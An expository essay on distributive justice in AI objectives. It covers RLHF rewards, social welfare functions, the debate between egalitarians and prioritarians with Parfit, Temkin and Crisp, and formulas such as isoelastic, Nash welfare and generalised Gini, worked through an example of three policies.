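# Distributive justice and equity in what AI is told to promote

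## What does it mean for an AI's objective to care about distribution?

Distributive justice is the part of moral and political philosophy that deals with how benefits and burdens should be shared among people. Its usual subjects are taxes, wages, medical care and the design of institutions, and it now also covers artificial intelligence. Organisations use AI systems to screen loan and job applicants and to rank what millions of people read, and researchers study systems that would decide who receives a donated kidney or a delivery of charitable food. Whoever builds such a system has to settle, openly or by default, what counts as a good result. One answer is the largest possible total of human wellbeing. Another gives weight to how that wellbeing is distributed, so that a smaller total can be better if more of it goes to those who have least.

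### Objectives, rewards and human ratings

An objective is the quantity or ranking that developers train or instruct an AI system to pursue. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the objective takes the form of a reward, a number the system receives after it acts. Training adjusts the system by trial and error to increase the total reward over time. In a game, the reward can be the score. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer from a language model, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers estimate one from people's judgements.

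*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers first fine-tune a model on good answers that people have written. Next they show annotators two answers to the same question and ask which is better. For example, when asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean an even split, and people pick an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Finally, the developers train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far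 from the model they started with.

The reward is one number per answer, which doesn't show who gained from the answer and who lost. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, notes that reinforcement learning resembles utilitarianism, the moral theory that tells us to bring about the greatest total happiness or wellbeing. Both look for the action that maximises some good. Gabriel suggests that theories like utilitarianism may therefore be easier to build into AI than theories based on rights, or on people having enough. But the resemblance is weaker when it comes to distribution, because reinforcement learning adds up reward over time, while utilitarianism adds up wellbeing across people. A developer could use reinforcement learning to maximise the wellbeing of the worst-off person by setting the reward equal to it.

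### One user and many

An assistant that plans meals for someone who lives alone has to balance cost, taste and health. These trade-offs all affect the same person, who can decide how to make them. Nobody gains at anybody else's expense, so no question of distribution comes up.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to other people. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he sees the polarisation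 and carries on, the system is doing what he wants but is not socially aligned.

The difference between the two is externalities, the economists' term for effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated. Social alignment allows some externalities. Korinek and Balwit accept that a system that creates a great deal of value but displaces some jobs may well be worth having, as long as society would choose that balance. But striking a balance means weighing one person's gain against another's loss, which requires a rule. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that once an algorithm's decisions affect more than one person, aligning it is a problem of social choice, the field that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In their view, developers who use RLHF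 largely avoid this problem by pooling everyone's ratings.

Distribution matters even for a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, because a developer who gives everyone the same algorithm is dividing its benefits among them, even if they never meet. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) describes a population whose members benefit to different degrees from the same algorithm, and offers two ways to judge it. One is the sum of the benefits to each type of user, weighted by how common the type is. The other, "uplift", requires that every type of user do better with the algorithm than without it. An algorithm that suits the most common users very well can score high on the sum and still leave a rarer type worse off than if they had worked alone.

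### Putting wellbeing into numbers

Wellbeing means how well a person's life goes for that person. On some accounts it consists of pleasant experience, on others of satisfied desires. The most widespread accounts, according to Gabriel, combine several goods, including health, security, education, autonomy and relationships. Wellbeing can differ from what people ask for. Nagel's *The Justification of Equality* quotes the philosopher Thomas Scanlon on a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denied that the man's claim to help with the monument is as strong as his claim to help with getting enough to eat would be. People who have had little may also learn to want little, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. An AI system that infers wellbeing from choices or ratings will then underestimate what such people lack.

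Any formula for distribution must express wellbeing in numbers that are comparable between people. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit treats each extra unit as a roughly equal benefit, however well off the recipient is, so someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. The units therefore cannot be sums of money, since the same sum usually does more for a poor person. Parfit also thought that precise differences in wellbeing do not exist, even in principle, and used figures only to show which benefits were larger and who was worse off.

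To say who is worst off, we have to compare levels of well-being between people, such as whether Jones's life is going better than Smith's. Maximising a total instead requires comparing changes, such as whether Jones would gain more than Smith loses. Some economists of the 1930s tried to avoid both kinds of comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, this left them with little beyond the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Few people object to this principle, but it can't settle whether most public policies are improvements, because they help some people and hurt others.

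Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge changes that create both winners and losers in 1939. On Kaldor's version, a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If the winners do compensate them, everybody gains, and the Pareto principle already supports the change. If they don't, the losers are still worse off, and the fact that they could have been compensated does little for them. Relying on people's rankings alone doesn't help much either. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no general method can turn people's separate rankings of three or more options into a consistent social ranking while meeting a short list of modest conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result. One way around this, used by distributive formulas, is to include information about how well off people are and compare it across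 persons.

With comparable numbers in hand, one can write a social welfare function: a rule that turns everyone's wellbeing levels into one score, or one ranking of outcomes. The best known is the utilitarian rule,

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ,

where w₁ is the wellbeing of the first person and so on through all n people. Korinek and Balwit see why the idea appeals to AI developers, who already train systems by maximising a number. They add two warnings. A social welfare function presupposes that society can rank all the options, which it often cannot, and in its common form it counts only consequences for individuals, leaving out duties that many people think binding.

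Developers already write such functions, and their reasons for choosing one are not always moral. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) uses the utilitarian rule for algorithms that must protect the privacy of the people whose data they process. The paper acknowledges that this rule gives the same score to a population in which half the people have welfare 1 and half have 0 as to one in which everybody has 0.5. Rules that distinguish the two populations can change sharply in response to one person's data, which makes privacy hard to guarantee. This is a sound technical reason to start with the utilitarian rule, but it has no bearing on which population is better. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), on how generative AI tools communicate with their users, instead scores outputs with a function that has an adjustable parameter for aversion to inequality, so whoever sets the parameter has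 to decide how much inequality matters.

### Equality, equity and fairness

Writers on AI use "equality", "equity" and "fairness" with overlapping meanings. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) gives them exact definitions. Equality holds when everyone receives the same amount. Equity holds when everyone receives at least as much as they need, whatever others get. A fairness measure is any function that scores each possible allocation from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair), so equality and equity are two fairness measures among many.

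Australia's Child Care Subsidy shows that definitions of equality can leave open whether families or children should receive equal shares. In the last quarter of 2024, it had a budget of 3.89 billion Australian dollars for about 1.02 million families with 1.45 million children. An equal split would give roughly 1,275 dollars a month to each family or 896 dollars a month to each child. Families with one child would prefer the split by family, and larger families the split by child. The government instead bases the subsidy on income. It pays 90% of a standard amount to families with incomes up to 83,280 dollars, lowers that rate by one percentage point for each additional 5,000 dollars, and pays nothing from 533,280 dollars upwards. Mendez and Kampik classify this as an equity-based approach.

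In *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness*, Kim et al. (2025) found that only 54 (27%) of 202 papers on human-computer interaction and algorithmic fairness that use the word "equity" or "inequity" define it. The definitions differ. Some papers mean distribution according to need, as when donated food goes first to the recipients who need it most. Some mean reward in proportion to contribution. Others mean equality, for instance that everybody in a group talks about the same amount. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary on fairness in testing and machine learning, distinguishes equal treatment from equal outcomes. Treating people differently can make their outcomes more equal. Social welfare functions are concerned with outcomes, which they measure in terms of wellbeing.

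### Spreading income and spreading wellbeing

A person can favour a more equal spread of money without thinking that equality matters in itself. In a 1977 lecture, Nagel called the reasoning behind this position a non-egalitarian argument for economic equality. It rests on diminishing marginal utility, which means that an extra amount of a good tends to benefit people less when they already have plenty.

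Suppose that wellbeing is the natural logarithm of income, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount. Moving 10,000 from someone who has 100,000 to someone who has 10,000 doubles the recipient's income, a gain of ln(20,000/10,000), or 0.693. The giver's income falls by a tenth, a loss of ln(100,000/90,000), or 0.105. Total wellbeing rises by 0.588, so a utilitarian approves of the transfer. If the sum of money is fixed and everyone benefits from it alike, total wellbeing is greatest when everyone has the same income. In practice a utilitarian might stop well short of equal incomes, because redistribution can weaken the incentive to work and invest and so shrink the sum.

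Concern of this sort is instrumental because it values equality for its effects, so it depends on facts that may turn out differently. If wellbeing rose in a straight line with income, the transfer would add nothing to the total. If people differ in how much they benefit from money, the same reasoning can even favor giving less to the person who is worse off. Suppose one person's wellbeing is the logarithm of income and another's is twice the logarithm, perhaps because the first has a disability that halves the benefit they get from money. A utilitarian with 90,000 to divide gives 30,000 to the disabled person and 60,000 to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes taxing disabled people for the benefit of others as a paradoxical but typical result of utilitarian policy.

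Diminishing utility is only one instrumental reason to care about distribution. Inequality can also breed envy and conflict, or put some people in the power of others, and a utilitarian will count all of these effects. Someone with an intrinsic concern for distribution still cares about it after counting them. Parfit isolated this concern with a case called the Divided World, in which neither half of humanity knows the other exists, so inequality between them cannot cause envy or domination. In one version, half the people are at a wellbeing level of 100 and half are at 200. In the other, everyone is at 145. The unequal world has the higher average, so anyone who still prefers the equal one has to say that the spread of wellbeing matters in itself or that benefits to those at 100 count for more.

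The two kinds of concern can be hard to tell apart in an AI system's objective. A sum of logarithms looks the same whether the figures inside it are incomes or wellbeing levels. If they are incomes, the formula may reflect only a belief that extra money benefits people less as their income rises, and a strict utilitarian could have written it. If they are wellbeing levels, the formula reflects the moral view that a unit of benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less.

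### Three policies

Imagine an AI planner that has to choose one of three policies for three people, Amir, Beth and Carl. The figures are their levels of wellbeing.

| Policy | Amir | Beth | Carl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 40 | 100 | 150 |
| Q | 25 | 40 | 70 | 135 |
| R | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

Every unit is an equal benefit, whoever receives it, and the figures already include all the effects of each policy. Amir's 10 under P, for example, reflects any resentment he would feel about Carl's position. Suppose too that none of the three deserves, or has a prior right to, more than the others. Some philosophers would refuse to choose a policy before knowing how each person came by what they have, and this assumption sets that question aside for now.

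The Pareto principle cannot rank the policies, because every switch from one to another makes somebody worse off. The utilitarian rule favors P, which has the largest total. A utilitarian can still care about Amir while choosing P. Nagel describes utilitarianism as giving each person something like a vote, weighted by the size of that person's interests. Amir's gain of 15 units from a move to Q counts in full, but Carl's loss of 30 outweighs it.

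The table measures wellbeing, so it already accounts for Amir getting more out of the same resources, and that can't be a further reason to choose Q. The case for Q has to be that 15 units for a person at 10 matter more than 30 units for a person at 100, that the gap of 90 between Amir and Carl is itself bad, or perhaps that nobody should have to live at 10. R is attractive because everyone is equally well off, and it is also the best of the three for Amir. But compared with Q, it gives him only 5 more units, while Beth gets 10 fewer and Carl gets 40 fewer.

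## Is inequality bad in itself, or do the worse off matter more?

Someone who prefers policy Q to policy P may object to the gap between Amir and Carl, or may simply think that Amir's low level makes his gain more urgent. A smaller example from Thomas Nagel helps to separate these reasons. Nagel imagines that he has two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. He can move the family to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. Parfit put numbers on the choice:

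| | First child | Second child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian chooses the suburb, because the first child gains 5 units there and the second loses only 1. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child, though he allowed that other considerations could outweigh that. One reason to choose the city is that it leaves a gap of 10 units between the children instead of 16. Another is that the second child is so badly off that one unit for him matters more than five for his sibling.

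Nagel called moving to the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit doubted that equality was Nagel's real reason, and asked whether helping the disabled child would be just as urgent if the child had no better-off sibling. He suspected Nagel would say yes. If so, the gap between the children isn't what makes the disabled child's needs urgent.

### Equality as one value among several

Telic egalitarians, in Parfit's terms, believe that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Their view is about which outcomes are better. Deontic egalitarians think we should sometimes aim for equality for another moral reason, for example because people have a right to equal shares. The two can disagree when nobody is responsible for an inequality. If some people are born healthier than others, a telic egalitarian can regret it even if nobody could have prevented it, while a deontic egalitarian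 sees no injustice. A deontic egalitarian also can't say that the equal version of the Divided World is better, because neither half of humanity has wronged the other. Social welfare functions rank outcomes, so only the telic view bears on them directly.

A pure egalitarian, who cares only about equality, would be indifferent between everyone living at a wellbeing level of 10 and everyone living at 100. Parfit thought most of us would also believe that it is better if people are better off, which makes us pluralists. Suppose everyone is at 150. Most pluralists would prefer a world with half the people at 199 and half at 200, since it has far more wellbeing and hardly any inequality. They would reject a world with half at 101 and half at 200, where the average is only half a unit higher and the inequality is large. But if half are at 200 and the rest are somewhere between 120 and 150, we may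 not know whether that is better or worse than everyone at 150. Parfit saw no principled way to decide how much wellbeing a given amount of equality is worth.

It is also hard to say what makes inequality bad. Hausman (2014) describes two people who enjoy a day's hike. The happier one is lucky enough to see an eagle. Egalitarians have to say that it would have been better if the less happy hiker had seen it instead, and Hausman asks why. In *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003), the philosopher Larry Temkin argues that inequality is bad because it is comparatively unfair. In his talk *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014), he appeals to a familiar reaction. If one child gets one piece of candy and another gets two, the first will immediately protest that it's unfair.

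Hausman objects that this explains little if "comparatively unfair" just means "unequal". But Temkin means something more specific. He thinks an inequality is typically unfair when some people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, and that a deserved inequality is not bad at all. This narrows down which inequalities are bad, but a sceptic can still ask why those are bad.

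In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), Roger Crisp suggests that the idea of comparative fairness grew out of envy, which sympathy then turned into anger at anyone's doing better than anyone else. Temkin finds this implausible, because egalitarians object even to inequalities between clan leaders and their followers in the distant past, when egalitarians today may be much better off than any of those leaders were. Some egalitarians also feel guilty about their own good fortune. Crisp had anticipated such cases, and claimed only that the principle began as envy, not that people who hold it now are envious. But a belief that began in envy can still be true, so his hypothesis alone is a weak objection to egalitarianism.

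### The levelling-down objection

A more serious problem arises when inequality disappears and nobody benefits. Under policy P, Amir is at 10, Beth at 40 and Carl at 100. Suppose a natural disaster brings Beth and Carl down to 10 and leaves Amir where he was. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be in one way a change for the better, however it came about. Parfit reported that many people find it absurd to see anything good in a change that harms some people and benefits nobody, and he named this the levelling-down objection.

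Some egalitarians, whom Parfit calls strong, think that an outcome can be worse overall because it is more unequal, even when it is better for some people and worse for nobody. They therefore reject the Pareto principle and sometimes prefer the levelled-down outcome. Moderate egalitarians always accept the Pareto principle. They agree that inequality is bad, but hold that when nobody loses, the benefits to those who gain outweigh it.

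Parfit showed that the moderate's concern for equality need not be trivial, even though this can make it seem always to give way to wellbeing. If everyone starts at 100, raising half the people to 101 adds a little inequality and a little wellbeing, and raising them to 200 adds a lot of both. As long as nobody loses, inequality can grow a great deal only if the better off gain a great deal, so a moderate can consistently hold that the gain always outweighs the added inequality. But a moderate can still reject a change in which half the people fall from 100 to 70 while the other half rise to 200, even though the gains are more than three times the losses.

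Moderates, then, never recommend levelling down. The objection still applies to them, because they believe that inequality is bad even when it is bad for no one. They have to say that the disaster made things better in one way, though much worse overall. They also have to say that if only some people were blind, it would be in one way better if everyone else lost their sight too, even though this wouldn't help those who were already blind. Temkin accepts this conclusion, but adds that nobody should blind anyone, since equality is only one of the things that matter.

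### Can an outcome be better if it is better for nobody?

Temkin thinks the objection gets much of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan: one outcome can be in some way worse (or better) than another only if it is in some way worse (or better) for somebody. He argues that we should reject the Slogan because of what Parfit called the non-identity problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) illustrates the problem with a woman who can conceive a child now, whose life will be barely worth living, or wait a couple of months and conceive a different child, who will be happy. Her choice doesn't affect anyone else's wellbeing. If she doesn't wait, the child she has cannot complain of being worse off, because that child would not have existed had she waited. The happy child never exists, so cannot complain either. The Slogan therefore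 implies that having the unhappy child is no worse. Most people think it clearly is worse, and if they are right, the Slogan is false.

The encyclopedia describes two answers from the philosopher Nils Holtug. One is that levelling down looks bad even to people who reject the Slogan. Suppose four people could be at either 1, 1, 5 and 5 or 3, 7, 10 and 15. The gaps are smaller in the first case, so egalitarians who measure inequality by gaps must call it better in one respect. But everyone is worse off in that case, including the people at the bottom, whose plight is surely the main concern of distributive justice.

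Holtug's other answer replaces the Slogan with a wider principle, which also counts benefits to people who would exist only in the alternative. Philosophers dispute whether existing can be better for someone than never existing, but if it can, then having the happy child would be better for that child, and we can call not having the child worse. Levelling down is still no improvement under this principle, since it benefits nobody who exists in either outcome.

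Temkin grants that a wider principle can deal with the unhappy child, but argues that it fails in other cases. Most people think it is bad in at least one respect if vicious sinners fare better than saints, even if giving the sinners what they deserve would not make the saints better off. Nobody is worse off because of the sinners' good fortune, so neither the Slogan nor the wider principle can explain what is wrong with it. If justice can matter without benefiting anyone, perhaps equality can too.

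Crisp proposes a principle designed to escape both problems: something that leaves a person worse off can count in favour of an outcome only if it benefits someone else. The principle applies only to choices that don't affect how many people will exist or who they will be, and it makes an exception for what people deserve. Temkin finds this exception arbitrary, because if Crisp admits one value that doesn't depend on anyone's wellbeing, he needs a reason for excluding comparative fairness.

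Temkin also has an example in which levelling up seems unfair. Some people happen to eat rare berries that make them immortal, while everyone else still has to die. A child asks why she must die when her friend Katie doesn't. Temkin thinks the child is right to call it unfair, even though the berries have made nobody's life worse.

The two sides disagree about what gives a person a complaint. Temkin holds that a person has a complaint within an outcome when they have less than others through no fault of their own. Amir has one under P, and nobody has one after the disaster. Matthew Adler, in work described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instead compares claims across outcomes, and each person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for them. Beth and Carl then have claims to P over the disaster, and Amir has no claim either way, so nothing counts in favour of levelling down.

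Parfit thought the levelling-down objection had great force but was not decisive, and the later exchange supports his view. Temkin gives good reasons to reject the Slogan, but a person can reject it and still see nothing good in the disaster. Parfit himself thought the objection was stronger than the principle people use to defend it.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Parfit's alternative, the priority view, is that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. This priority depends on people's absolute level, not on how they compare with others. Parfit's analogy is that people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe than people lower down, but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, a prioritarian thinks it urgent to help Amir because he is at 10, and would think it just as urgent if Carl did not exist.

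On this view wellbeing has diminishing moral importance, much as money has diminishing utility. Some people do get more out of extra money than others who are poorer, but the claim that benefits to the worse off matter more is a moral one and has no such exceptions. Every benefit still counts for something, so prioritarians see nothing good in the disaster that brings Beth and Carl down to Amir's level. They also need only one principle, while a pluralist egalitarian has to balance two.

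The priority view does not by itself imply that Nagel should move to the city. The second child would gain one unit there, and the first child would gain five in the suburb, so for the city to be the better choice, the second child's unit must count for more than five times as much as the first child's average unit. Someone who gives only mild priority to the worse off will choose the suburb. Parfit thought we have to use our judgement to decide how much priority to give, just as egalitarians do to decide how much equality matters.

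Prioritarians look only at absolute levels, so they can ignore people whom a choice does not affect, a property called separability. Parfit had earlier defended this idea with an argument against average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the average quality of all lives. If the ancient Egyptians lived very well, a birth today is more likely to lower the average and so to count as bad. Parfit objected that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument also works when the population is fixed. If relative position matters in itself, a choice that affects only people alive today may depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

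Temkin accepts that the value of a choice can depend on people it doesn't affect. In *Equality, Priority or What?* (2003), he argues that the priority view is no substitute for egalitarianism. The encyclopedia recounts his example of space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. In one version, the inhabitants are much better off than everyone on other planets, and in the other they are much worse off. Their own wellbeing and the benefit are the same in both versions, so a prioritarian must see the diversion as equally valuable. Temkin thinks the travellers should make a larger personal sacrifice if the inhabitants are worse off than everyone else in the universe.

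Prioritarians can point to another difference between the cases. When the inhabitants are the best off, it is a pity that the asteroid cannot go to a planet where people are at a lower level. This explains why we might feel less pleased about helping them, but it gives the travellers no reason to sacrifice more when the inhabitants are the worst off, so a prioritarian has to deny that they should. Rendall, a political scientist, argues instead that claims to benefits are comparative and that worse-off people have stronger ones, which can account for an example of Temkin's that at first looks egalitarian. This may bring the priority view closer to Temkin's judgement, but it risks giving up what Parfit's analogy was meant to show, that the priority a person gets does not depend on how well off others are.

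### Having enough

Sufficientarians think egalitarians and supporters of the priority view both overstate how much distribution matters. In 1987 Harry Frankfurt argued that economic equality is unimportant in itself, and that what matters is everyone having enough. Temkin replies that most of Frankfurt's arguments are aimed at a straw man, because egalitarians agree that inequality of money, as such, is not what matters. Crisp applies the idea of having enough to wellbeing, where it does conflict with both views.

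Crisp first considers absolute priority for the worst-off person. In his example, one person has a welfare level of 8.9, a thousand people are at 9.1 and another thousand are at 100. The person at 8.9 is in serious pain, and the thousand at 9.1 are in pain that is almost as bad. We can either give her a chocolate, which raises her to 9, or relieve the pain of the thousand at 9.1, which raises them to 100. Absolute priority requires us to give her the chocolate, which Crisp finds almost as absurd as levelling down. He concludes that any sensible form of priority must take account of the size of the benefits and the number of people who get them.

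Crisp then argues that even this more moderate priority should stop at some point. In his Beverly Hills case, which Temkin reports, we can give fine wine either to 10 Rich people, raising them from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 Super-rich people, raising them from 90 to 92. Crisp thinks the wine should go to the Super-rich and that the Rich have no special claim to it. He explains our concern for the worse off by asking what an impartial and compassionate spectator would feel. Such a spectator feels compassion for people until their lives are sufficiently good. Non-trivial benefits to people below that threshold take absolute priority, and the worse off among them count for more, but nobody above the threshold gets priority.

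Our judgment about this example depends largely on its numbers. The Super-rich would gain 20,000 units in all and the Rich only 20, so a prioritarian will agree with Crisp about the wine unless a unit matters a thousand times more at 80 than at 90. To test his stronger claim, we have to compare one Rich person with one Super-rich person. Temkin suspects that the labels also mislead us, because we picture film stars who have more money than they need and are in fact equally well off.

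Temkin's own test is an example about his daughters, Andrea and Becky. Both have wonderful lives, but Andrea's is slightly better in every way. She keeps finding $20 bills on her walks, while Becky looks just as carefully and never finds any. If Temkin spotted a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it. Many people will agree that it would be better for Becky to find the money, even though she doesn't need anyone's compassion. Egalitarians and prioritarians can both explain why, but Crisp can't.

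Holtug raises a similar problem for a high threshold. Suppose wellbeing is proportional to length of life, and 100 years is enough. Half the population lives for 300 years and half for 100, but we could share out a life-prolonging drug so that everyone lives for 200. Holtug thinks we should share the drug equally, but Crisp's principle gives us no reason to, because the total is the same and everyone has enough either way.

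The threshold also creates a problem because a benefit to one person just below it outweighs any number of much larger benefits to people just above it. This resembles the chocolate case, which Crisp used against absolute priority. His exception for trivial benefits helps, but a barely non-trivial benefit to someone below the threshold still outweighs any benefits to people above it.

The choice of threshold can also settle the whole decision. Suppose a planner first makes sure, as far as it can, that Amir, Beth and Carl have enough, and then maximises the total. It chooses P if enough means 10, Q if 20, and R if 30. The idea of a sufficiently good life is too imprecise to determine which figure is right.

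### One ranking, two justifications

Egalitarians and prioritarians often recommend the same thing, and a mathematical result, the decomposition theorem, shows how far the agreement can go. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, the theorem covers rankings that depend only on people's wellbeing, treat everyone alike and obey the Pareto principle. They must also count it as an improvement to move wellbeing from a better-off to a worse-off person so that the gap shrinks, and must not change abruptly when wellbeing changes very slightly. For any such ranking there is some measure of inequality, I, that produces the same ranking through the score

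total wellbeing − I.

Every standard prioritarian ranking meets these conditions. One example adds up the square roots of people's wellbeing, so that each further unit a person gets counts for less. Under policy P, the square roots of 10, 40 and 100 add up to 19.49. Amir, Beth and Carl would reach the same sum if each were at 42.2. Their total would then be 126.6, which is 23.4 less than the 150 they have under P. This difference can serve as the measure of inequality, since it is the most wellbeing that could be lost in making everyone equal without the result ranking below P.

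| Policy | Sum of square roots | Total wellbeing | Inequality, I | Total minus I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 19.49 | 150 | 23.4 | 126.6 |
| Q | 19.69 | 135 | 5.8 | 129.2 |
| R | 16.43 | 90 | 0 | 90.0 |

Both scores put Q first, P second and R last. A prioritarian can defend this ranking by saying Amir's gains matter more, and a moderate egalitarian by saying the lower inequality in Q is worth the loss of 15 units. After the disaster that leaves everyone at 10, I falls to zero, but the total minus I is only 30. The egalitarian thinks the fall in I was the one good thing about the disaster, while the prioritarian regards I as a by-product of the arithmetic. An AI planner that chooses between known outcomes will act the same way whichever of them wrote its objective. When outcomes are uncertain, the choice of score can matter, because two scores can rank outcomes identically while their averages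 rank gambles differently.

Some penalties for inequality work differently. Suppose a developer subtracts twice the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person from the total. P then scores 150 − 180, or −30, while an outcome with everyone at 10 scores 30. The planner would therefore bring Beth and Carl down to Amir's level. A strong egalitarian might do the same in some cases, but few developers would intend it. To rule this out, a developer can check that the score always rises when one person becomes better off and nobody else's level changes.

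The developer also has to decide whose wellbeing the planner needs data on. If a choice affects only Amir and Beth, a prioritarian can ignore Carl's wellbeing. An egalitarian who shares Temkin's view of the asteroid can't, because how much it matters to help Amir may depend on how well off Carl is.

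## Which formulas give weight to distribution?

The sum of square roots, which puts Q ahead of P, is one of many formulas that favour the worse off. They don't all rank outcomes the same way, so a developer who wants an AI planner to give weight to distribution has to choose among them. Each formula takes a list of wellbeing levels, w₁ to wₙ, and turns it into a score or a ranking.

### Sums that favour the worse off

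The utilitarian rule adds up the levels as they stand. A prioritarian rule first puts each level through a function g and then adds up the results:

W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ).

The function must always increase with wellbeing, so that every benefit counts for something, but increase more slowly at higher levels, so that a benefit counts for less the better off the recipient is. Mathematicians call such a function strictly increasing and strictly concave. The square root, for example, grows by 0.154 when wellbeing goes from 10 to 11, but by only 0.050 when it goes from 100 to 101.

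Many functions have this shape, so prioritarianism is a whole family of rankings. The best-known members use the isoelastic function, also named after the economist Anthony Atkinson:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or g(w) = ln w when γ = 1.

Here γ (gamma) is the priority parameter. When γ is zero, the formula is the utilitarian rule, and when γ is one half, it is twice the square root. Adler and Treich (2015) explain in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* that if one person is K times better off than another, a small benefit to the worse-off person counts K^γ times as much as the same benefit to the better-off person. Under policy P, Carl is ten times better off than Amir, so a small benefit to Amir counts about 3.2 times as much as the same benefit to Carl when γ is one half, 10 times as much when γ is 1, and 100 times as much when γ is 2.

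Under the isoelastic rule, P ranks highest while γ is below about 0.43, Q from there to about 6.6, and R beyond that. Q has such a wide range because R helps Amir so little and harms the others so much. A planner that prefers R has to count a small benefit to someone at 25 roughly 900 times as much as the same benefit to someone at 70.

Engineers call the same formula alpha fairness. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) recommends it and several other social welfare functions as objectives for AI systems that make decisions such as who gets a mortgage.

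### Nash welfare and its baseline

When γ is 1, the score is a sum of logarithms, which equals the logarithm of a product. The rule therefore ranks outcomes by the product of everyone's wellbeing. This product is called Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, who used a product of gains to solve bargaining problems. It is 40,000 for P, 70,000 for Q and 27,000 for R. The rule gives equal weight to equal percentage changes. Moving from P to Q multiplies Amir's level by 2.5 and Carl's by 0.7, which multiplies the product by 1.75.

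The product depends on where each person's scale starts. Suppose we add 50 to Carl's figure under every policy. Each total rises by 50, so the utilitarian ranking stays the same. But the products become 60,000 for P, 120,000 for Q and 72,000 for R, which moves R ahead of P. Multiplying Carl's figures by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking doesn't change. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) compares this kind of change to one person counting in dollars and another in euros. Nash welfare therefore doesn't need a common unit of wellbeing, but it needs a baseline from which to measure each person's gains.

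In bargaining, the usual baseline is what each party would have if they reached no agreement. Suppose that without an agreement Amir and Beth would be at 0 and Carl at 60. Policy P gives them gains of 10, 40 and 40, with a product of 16,000. Q gives them gains of 25, 40 and 10, with a product of 10,000. R would leave Carl below his baseline, so he would refuse it. Nash welfare is now highest under P, because the baseline protects the advantage Carl started with. Nash welfare is a prioritarian rule about wellbeing only if everyone has the same baseline.

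Logarithms can also remove information that a developer meant to include. Chen and Hooker trained a model on 800 people from a German credit dataset and used it to estimate how likely 200 others were to repay a loan. Each of the 200 requested a random amount of up to 100, and the bank had 5,000 to lend. Chen and Hooker measured an applicant's wellbeing as the size of the loan times the probability of repayment. Under the utilitarian rule, older applicants, whom the model rated more likely to repay, received a larger share of their requests than younger ones. The sum of logarithms treated the two groups more equally, but the bank approved a smaller share of the money requested overall.

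The logarithm of p × d is ln p + ln d, and the bank controls only d, so the probability of repayment, p, does not affect who gets the money. It would if the formula counted a default as a harm to the borrower. Chen and Hooker describe defaults as devastating to home buyers, but their formula assigns a wellbeing of zero both to a borrower who defaults and to an applicant who gets no loan.

### Ranks, minimums and thresholds

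A generalised Gini rule leaves wellbeing as it is and gives each person a weight that depends on their place in the ranking:

W = k₁w₍₁₎ + k₂w₍₂₎ + … + kₙw₍ₙ₎,

where w₍₁₎ is the lowest level, w₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on, and the weights are positive and get smaller from k₁ to kₙ. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, policy P scores 3 × 10 + 2 × 40 + 1 × 100, or 210. Q scores 225 and R 180. *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (2024) sets this family beside Atkinson's. In Atkinson's, a person's own level settles how much a further benefit to them counts, while in the Gini family it depends on how many people are below them.

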